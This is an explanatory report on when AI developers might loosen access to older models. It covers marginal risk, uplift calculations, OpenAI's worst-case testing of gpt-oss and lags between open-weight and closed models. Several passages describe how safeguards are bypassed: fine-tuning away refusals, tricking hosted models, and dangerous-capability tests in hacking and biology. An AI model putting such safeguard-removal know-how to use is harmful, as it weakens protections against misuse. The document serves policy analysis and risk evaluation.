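# Relaxing access restrictions on AI models as they age

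## What it means to loosen access to an older AI model

AI developers restrict who can use their most capable models and what those people can do with them, partly because they fear misuse. A model that helps a security team find holes in its own software can also help an intruder find them. But models age fast. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped an index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. By the time a model is two years old, its developer has usually replaced it more than once, and other organisations may have released stronger models that anyone can download.

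A restriction that made sense when a model launched may later protect very little. One response is to loosen access in planned steps as the model ages. Loosening means any step that lets more people use a model or gives the same people deeper access to it. Publishing the whole model is the largest of several such steps.

### Weights and hosted access

A language model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. To produce text, a computer combines the user's words with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next word.

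Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this arithmetic on their own machines. They can also change the weights by training the model further on examples they choose, known as fine-tuning, and can use this to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A user with hosted access doesn't get the weights, but sends text to servers run by the developer or a partner and gets text back. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a hosted service can check who its users are, limit how much they ask for and block them at any time, while someone who runs a model locally can work unmonitored.

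Someone who has a model's file may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public weights, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips even in compressed form, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Renting machines avoids the upfront cost, and some smaller models run on a personal computer. The expense also protects against misuse less than it seems to. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest public models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that one such group can remove the safeguards and post the altered version for everyone else.

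### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a similar scale with seven positions. Six levels matter most for an ageing model.

At the most closed level, only the developer's staff use the model. Outsiders know only what the developer announces, and may not know the model exists. The developer has complete control, but no one else can study the model or find its faults.

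The next group to get access is vetted partners, organisations the developer trusts to use the model on its servers, often for a stated purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two such tiers for approved cyber defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The developer decides who gets access and can revoke it, but, as Solaiman noted, it cannot fully see whether an approved user shares a password or a screen with someone it never approved.

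General hosted use opens the model to anyone who signs up, through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. Users can ask for whatever they like and build products on the answers. The developer can still log requests, filter them, close accounts and repair a fault for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, but a developer that notices an attack can at least respond to it.

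Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer's servers train a variant of the model on them, and the customer uses that variant without receiving its weights. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job. But it has less control over the model's behaviour than before, because fine-tuning can override safety training even on a hosted model, as Tse and colleagues observe. This level of access can also shrink over time. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

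Deep access goes to a few selected researchers, usually people who test models for dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access for such testers into three grades:

- Black-box access allows questions and answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internal values, for instance the probabilities that the model assigns to candidate words.
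- White-box access opens up all the intermediate values, the gradients (which measure how a change in each weight would change the output) and custom fine-tuning.

Researchers can do much of their white-box study through a controlled interface on the developer's servers, without receiving the model file. The developer keeps the protection of contracts, activity logs and expiring accounts, but takes on risks that ordinary hosting does not carry. Testers can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a dishonest tester could misuse a version that does not refuse requests. Such access remains rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside testers as often limited to black-box use, at the developer's discretion. The case for deeper access is particularly strong for older models because, as Charnock and colleagues note, nobody can repeat an earlier test unless the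 same model stays available after newer ones replace it.

Downloadable weights are at the open end of the range of access. Anyone can run, inspect, modify and share the model, which is then called an open-weight model. "Open source" is usually the wrong name, because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and training code. The developer's remaining control comes from the licence and any safety training in the weights. Users can remove the safety training, and Tse and colleagues report that people who upload modified copies do not reliably keep the licence restrictions. A developer may try to limit access by approving each downloader individually, but this does not work well. In 2022 the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company offered it as a hosted service and before it had published the weights.

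The six levels differ in how many people have access as well as in how deep that access goes, so they do not form a strict order from least to most open. A white-box researcher has much deeper access to a model than a fine-tuning customer, but there may be ten such researchers and a hundred thousand such customers. A developer can therefore deepen access for a few people without changing it for everyone else.

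### Superseded, retired and published models

Several words for old models sound alike and describe different things.

| Term | Meaning | Can the public use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded | The developer has replaced it with a more capable model | Often yes |
| Deprecated | The developer has announced that it will withdraw the model | Yes, until the withdrawal date |
| Retired | Ordinary public availability has ended | No |
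| Preserved | The developer keeps the weights of a retired model in storage | No |
| Published | Anyone may download the weights | Yes, for as long as copies exist |

Companies use slightly different terms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page also has a "legacy" category for models that no longer get updates and may be deprecated later. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page uses "sunset" and "shut down" for what Anthropic calls retirement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, while OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones.

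A company can also withdraw a model from one product and keep it available in another. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but left the model in the API. Developers can use the November 2024 version there until January 14, 2027, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

A model's retirement has little to do with how dangerous it is. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this prevents researchers from making comparisons over time. Access to a closed model therefore usually tightens with age, going from wide hosted use to none. Anthropic has committed to keeping its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", without saying whether it would host them or publish their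 weights.

### Why publication is different

A developer can widen or narrow access at every level short of publication. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it deprecated GPT-4o, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time to move their work across. If OpenAI had instead opened a model too widely, it could have narrowed access again just as quickly. Some harm might have happened in the meantime, but it would not have continued indefinitely.

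A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one whose weights it has published, as Tse and colleagues point out. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take down a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. The developer also cannot count on fixes reaching every copy, because each holder decides whether to install them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, notes both that nobody can recall the weights and that users can get around the safeguards built into them.

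This asymmetry is a reason to wait, because a developer that withholds a model's weights today can still publish them next year, but cannot recall them once they are public. Suppose that a year from now somebody discovers a training method that makes an old model far better at writing malware. If the model is hosted, its developer can withdraw it or tighten the filters. If the weights are public, anyone with a copy can use the method on it.

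A developer may still have good reason to release an older model's weights, because delay hurts people who would have used them well, such as researchers who need to see inside a model, hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside company, and speakers of languages that no large firm serves. The permanence of a release matters a great deal when no comparable model is public, and probably much less when ten are free to download. Researchers discuss this idea as marginal risk.

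Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a reason to do it last. Z.ai followed this order with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, hosted access followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Researchers call this staged release, and it goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

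### A locked model that is weaker than free ones

The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI describes as OpenAI's flagship at the time, is a clear example of the problem. It scores 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of tests into a single number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025, scores 141, and the uncertainty ranges for the two models do not overlap. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, scores 153. The gap between GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 is nearly three times the roughly 8 points that, by Epoch AI's measure, separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

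OpenAI still has not published GPT-4o's weights, and from January even paying customers will lose ordinary access to the model. This raises the question of whether publishing the weights would make anyone less safe.

The scores alone are not enough to answer that, because they measure general ability, and a model that is weaker overall might still be better at a particular harmful task. The choice of model also matters. OpenAI released o1 only four weeks after this version of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI scores it at 143, slightly above gpt-oss-120b and well below GLM-5.2. Whether the public already had a model as capable as o1 therefore depends on which downloadable model it is compared with. Developers also keep models closed to protect trade secrets and their competitive position, and those reasons can outlast concerns about misuse.

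A developer that restricts a model for safety reasons should either have a condition for lifting the restriction or argue that no such condition exists. The event, date or test result that permits a developer to loosen access is called a trigger, and the main proposals differ over what it should be. Under one proposal, the developer promises to release a model's weights a fixed time after its launch or replacement. This is easy to check but takes no account of what the model can do. Under another, the developer releases the weights once people can already download equally capable models. A more demanding approach requires evidence that even a deliberately altered copy would add little danger, or that defences are strong enough to handle the danger it adds. The remaining option is to preserve the weights without releasing them, and to give researchers and users attached to the model hosted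 access instead. A developer can combine these approaches, for example by widening hosted access on a set date while withholding the weights until the test results are available.

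## Why a model's added danger can fall as alternatives appear

Whether publishing GPT-4o's weights would make anyone less safe depends largely on what people who would misuse the model can already get. The marginal risk of a release is the harm expected next year if the developer releases the model minus the harm expected if it doesn't, with everything else held constant.

Suppose fraudsters would steal $50 million next year with the tools they have, and $51 million if a certain model were released. The marginal risk of the release is the extra $1 million. It is still $1 million if the fraudsters use the new model for half of their thefts, because they would have carried out nearly all of those thefts anyway. The absolute risk, meaning the total expected harm, is $51 million. A release can therefore have a low marginal risk when the absolute risk is very high, and much of the dispute about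 marginal risk comes from this.

### How the argument developed

Engineers compared risks this way before anyone did so for AI models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early treatment of the added danger from open-weight models. It proposes six steps for assessing a particular misuse. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and writes down the remaining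 assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they did not show on their own that open models had increased it.

They worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had free tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image-editing software had made such pictures possible for years, but people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

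The conclusion about cybersecurity applied to the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues said it assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic has since withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). An analyst who repeated the six steps for a newer model could easily get a different answer.

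The US government took up the approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the President from an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes the risk larger than it would be with the weights closed.
- The risk is larger than the one from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
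- The risk goes beyond what models with public weights have already made possible.

Marginal risk depends on the date because of the condition about models that are already public. A model can meet that condition at launch and fail it two years later, even though its weights haven't changed.

NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence for restricting a model may emerge only after its release. A superseded closed model is easier to assess because its developer often has a year or more of records showing how customers used and abused it, and can compare it with existing rivals.

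By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This comparison is at best a rough guide to added danger, because a misuser may not have access to the best closed models.

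### A formula for uplift

Uplift is the extra help that a model gives a particular misuser with a particular harmful task. A simple formula captures the main idea:

Uplift = max(0, C − B)

C is the capability a misuser could get from the model after the best modification they could afford. B is the capability of the best alternative the same misuser could get on that date. "Max" means the larger of the two values. It keeps uplift from falling below zero, because a misuser doesn't have to use the model if the alternative is better.

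Suppose we measure capability as the percentage of a task's steps that someone can complete with a tool's help. A misuser who obtained and modified the weights of a new closed model could complete 60% of the steps. With the best downloadable alternative, they can complete 35%. Publishing the weights at that point would give an uplift of 60 − 35 = 25 percentage points.

Two years later, better open-weight models have raised the alternative to 58. Fine-tuning methods have also improved, so the old model could now reach 64. The uplift is 64 − 58 = 6 points. An analyst who reused the original figure of 60 would have calculated an uplift of 2 points. If the alternative had risen to 70 instead, the uplift would be zero.

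Both C and B depend on who the misuser is. Zhang lists six attributes that an evaluator should specify before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might help a novice a great deal but add nothing for a state laboratory that already employs specialists. The evaluator also has to assume the same misuser, with the same budget, when testing the model and its alternatives. Comparing a heavily modified old model with an unmodified rival would exaggerate the uplift.

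The formula covers one task at a time, so an evaluator has to repeat the calculation for every harmful task that matters. To get from uplift to marginal risk, the evaluator must also estimate how many people would attempt the task, how much the extra capability would raise their chance of success, and how much damage they would do. Six points of uplift may hardly matter, or may get people past the one step that had always stopped them.

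A result of zero also needs some caution. Williams and colleagues examined when misuse would stay level after a company relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's, and the same conditions apply here. Misusers must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that people always know about the riskiest model or can always switch easily. They also think a second model is unlikely to add nothing, since two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone. GPT-4o is probably much better known than the stronger models that anyone can download, so its release might attract people who had never looked for those.

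### Which alternatives count as the baseline

The choice of B can change the answer completely. In the table below, the old model reaches 60 at launch and 64 two years later, as in the example above.

| Baseline | Its capability at launch | Uplift at launch | Its capability two years later | Uplift two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 20 | 40 | 20 | 44 |
| Best open-weight model | 35 | 25 | 58 | 6 |
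| Closed model with imperfect safeguards | 45 | 15 | 66 | 0 |

Measured against a search engine, the old model never becomes safer to publish. Its uplift even grows slightly, because people learn to modify it better while the search engine stays the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this type of baseline. It first estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice, and then calculates how much the models add. This is a good way to learn how AI has changed a risk overall, but it cannot show whether one more release would make a difference now.

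*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used, so two companies could both report "low marginal risk" and mean quite different things.

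The argument for opening older models relies on a post-AI baseline, and the open-weight row is the natural one for decisions about publishing weights. How quickly the baseline in that row rises varies by task and has to be measured.

It is harder to judge whether a closed model counts as an alternative. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe. If a misuser can trick a strong hosted model into helping, then a weaker downloadable one may add no danger. But misuse of a hosted model leaves traces. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

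A hosted model's weaknesses may also be temporary. Suppose its developer fixes the safeguards a month after somebody publishes the old model's weights. The baseline falls from 66 to 58, the score of the best remaining alternative. The old model's uplift rises from zero to 6, and nobody can recall the weights. Weaknesses in hosted models are therefore a reasonable argument for widening hosted access to an older model, but a poor one for publishing its weights.

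### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before it published gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure both the model's danger and the danger already posed by available alternatives. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate reveals little about the danger of a model whose refusals anyone can remove. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made dangerous versions of the model and tested those.

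The researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general ability. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which probably gave them an advantage over most real attackers.

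For comparison, OpenAI chose three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. In the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent a user who tricks the hosted model or breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. In the cybersecurity tests, it used ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
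|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long answers on biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly higher | Lower |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | About level |
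| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not compared | Lower |

Fine-tuning made the most difference in biology. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the expert level of 54% on finding errors in protocols.

The extra training barely helped with hacking. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

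Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but left the final judgement to a wider process that also considered threats and safeguards. The case also had an absolute part, because fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

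The study's main weaknesses bias its result in opposite directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably set B too low and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they worked with limited training data and simple tools, and a more inventive attacker might have achieved a higher C. Some score differences were also smaller than the tests' margins of error, and OpenAI had a stake in the result because it was assessing a model it wanted to publish.

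The baseline changed during the study. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped run the outside biology tests, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so those results include neither model. A developer could use the same study design for an older closed model, but would have to choose the comparison models again on the day of the decision.

### When small increases add up

A model's narrow lead over its rivals does not measure how capable they have all become. Zhang points out that the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could take public models to dangerous levels without a clear jump at any single release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning.

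Suppose the best public model scores 30 on a harmful task, and developers may publish any model that beats the current best by no more than 5 points. If each new release scores 4 points higher than the last, every release is allowed, and after ten releases the public has a model that scores 70.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the concept more bluntly. It argues that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by moving at the same speed in smaller steps, and that having many developers multiplies the problem. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

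The author had also suggested that one developer's marginal risk should be roughly the total risk divided by the number of developers. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The author conceded that the division was too simple. The example still supports the original complaint, because each of the three developers could truthfully report a small marginal risk even though catastrophe is probable.

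The post compares AI companies to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. The comparison works well for accidents, since two such laboratories would leak about twice as often as one. It is weaker for the misuse of published weights, because most people who would use a second model of equal ability could have used the first.

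Williams and colleagues also warn that if every company measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for the industry. Once a reckless developer has published a dangerous model, a careful developer may prevent little misuse by keeping an equivalent model closed. But if companies expect to relax their rules whenever a rival does, one careless release could lead to many others. To limit this, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stay more protective than the rival and to announce any reduction in its safeguards.

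The objection that small increases accumulate applies mainly to rules that allow such increases. It has less force against a developer that publishes an old model only when the public already has something at least as capable, because no number of such releases would improve the best public tool. Measurement error weakens this defence, though. When a test is uncertain by several points, some models that appear level with the public ones will really be slightly better. Releasing one of these raises the baseline for the next comparison, and mistakes in the other direction do not lower it again.

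### Ceilings, frozen baselines and reviews

One reply is to set an absolute limit that applies whatever other developers have done. Tse and colleagues call such limits red lines, and say that a developer should suspend a release that crosses one until it has re-evaluated the model. In the example of the ten releases, a ceiling of 60 would have stopped the eighth. Tse and colleagues would also set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They let the limits depend on how much harm a society can absorb, so better defences could justify a higher ceiling.

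Once somebody else has published a model above a developer's ceiling, keeping an equally capable old model closed may deprive researchers of something useful while preventing little misuse. But if the developer drops the ceiling at that point, the ceiling only holds until another developer exceeds it. In its report, NTIA leans towards keeping the ceiling, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The case for keeping it is strongest when misusers might not know about the other model or could combine the two.

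Another reply is to freeze the baseline at an earlier date. The ten releases have together added 40 points to the original score of 30, which is much harder to dismiss than ten separate increases of 4. In a June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described drawbacks to both approaches without choosing between them. A moving baseline can allow "risk creep", while a fixed one can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

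A developer that used only a frozen baseline would keep an ageing model restricted indefinitely, as the search-engine row of the table showed. The frozen baseline is more useful as a second figure. A developer could report that publishing an old model would add 6 points to what the public can get today, and that public models have already added 38 points to what a search engine offered. The first figure measures the effect of this decision, and the second measures the danger that had already built up.

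Somebody also has to track the total danger. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. A single company can do this for its own models, but it has little influence over everyone else's. NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks itself, including the time open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if necessary. Because a review can stop only future releases, the limit has to be set below the level of danger it is meant to prevent.

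## How quickly openly available models catch up

When opening an old closed model would stop adding danger depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up with it. Researchers measure this as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and seven months. But they cover different skills and use different methods, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill may be longer.

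### Computing a lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time from the earliest date a closed model scored at least as high (T) to the date the open model's weights became public (D). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes this lag as D − T.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026. It scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. The lag was 64 days, the time since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows each day until a stronger open-weight model appears, an average over several months is more informative than the figure on a release day.

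Open-weight models can match an older closed model while still trailing the frontier. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open-weight model had reached that score, so nobody could yet measure the lag for it. A decision about an older model should depend on whether open-weight models have matched it, however far ahead the frontier has moved.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI accepts statistical ties, so it counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on Epoch's index and GPT-4 scored 126. Requiring the open model to score higher gives longer lags.

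### Lags in general ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that openly available models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag occasionally disappeared. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

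Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as matching the closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was 8 points. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

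Epoch AI described the four-month lag as slightly larger than its earlier estimate. But the earlier confidence interval included four months, and the method had changed, so the lag may not have grown.

By Raschka's count, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the time, so without the Chinese models the lag on December 3 would have been about six months instead of three. A developer that relies on a short lag is therefore relying on Chinese companies to keep publishing their models' weights.

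The choice of tests can change the measured lag even between the same two models. Raschka put DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, exactly 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, used its own set of tests and found R1 12.1 points short of o1-preview. On those tests, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

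Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open-weight and leading closed models moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new technique and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models caught up with the first leading closed model of each cycle in about half the time it took in the previous cycle. In the latest cycle, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three cycles are weak evidence of a trend, and the pattern also suggests that a lag measured late in one cycle may not predict the lag at the start of the next.

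### Lags in hacking ability

For misuse, a lag in a dangerous skill matters more than a lag in general ability, and researchers have measured hacking most closely. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in summer 2026. The best open-weight model in the comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. With five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking into websites, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

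AISI also tested models on longer simulated attacks. It estimates that one of these, a 32-step attack across a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

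UK AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it plans badly over many steps, even if it has the necessary hacking skill. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results from many tests using a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

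In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag may have grown because closed models improved sharply in April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that its result for GLM-5.2 could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

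Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, thinks Z.ai's openly available model GLM-5.3 caught up fairly quickly. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced it. They meant that GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working attacks on its own, which is a looser standard than matching Mythos Preview's score.

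### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for GLM-5.2 alone range from about three months to nearly seven.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
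| Cloutier and colleagues, long coding and research tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |

Public tests probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Their questions are online, so developers can train a model on very similar tasks, and its score then rises faster than its usefulness. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. The tests also differ in content and difficulty, so keeping one unpublished doesn't explain the whole difference. But Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and thinks their developers may tune them more to public tests. It concludes that its four-month estimate may be too short.

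Some tests have also become too easy to show a gap. On a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, although CAISI found Opus 4.8 clearly stronger at hacking and programming.

The lag also varies by subject. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* reports an average lag of just under five months across 18 tests. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while in most other subjects it grew moderately. When the date in the title passed, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind. The newsletter Interconnects AI predicts that open-weight models will stay closest in coding, because so much code is public and a computer can check whether a program works. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built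 furniture.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also helps open-weight models catch up. Once a closed model is on sale, competitors can collect its answers and train on them. Cloutier and colleagues list this among the reasons technical secrets don't last. Interconnects AI argues that distillation gets too much credit for Chinese progress, and that practice tasks with automatic scoring matter at least as much, especially when they resemble the tests used to evaluate models. If both are right, open-weight models should catch up fastest on skills that many customers can use in a closed model and that developers can easily score. Competitors can collect far fewer answers from a closed model that only a few partners may use, so open-weight models could take longer to match it.

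Finally, companies have models they haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counting from the end of training would lengthen DeepSeek-V2's lag behind GPT-4 from about 14 months to about 21. This matters a lot for estimating how far the public is behind the best existing model, but much less for deciding whether to open an older one, because the developer can compare that model's score directly with the scores of models people can now download.

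### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. UK AISI says that its hacking results support no conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a model that confidently described an unworkable procedure would have done just as well. The result therefore shows how weak GLM-5.2's safeguards are but provides little evidence about its skill in biology.

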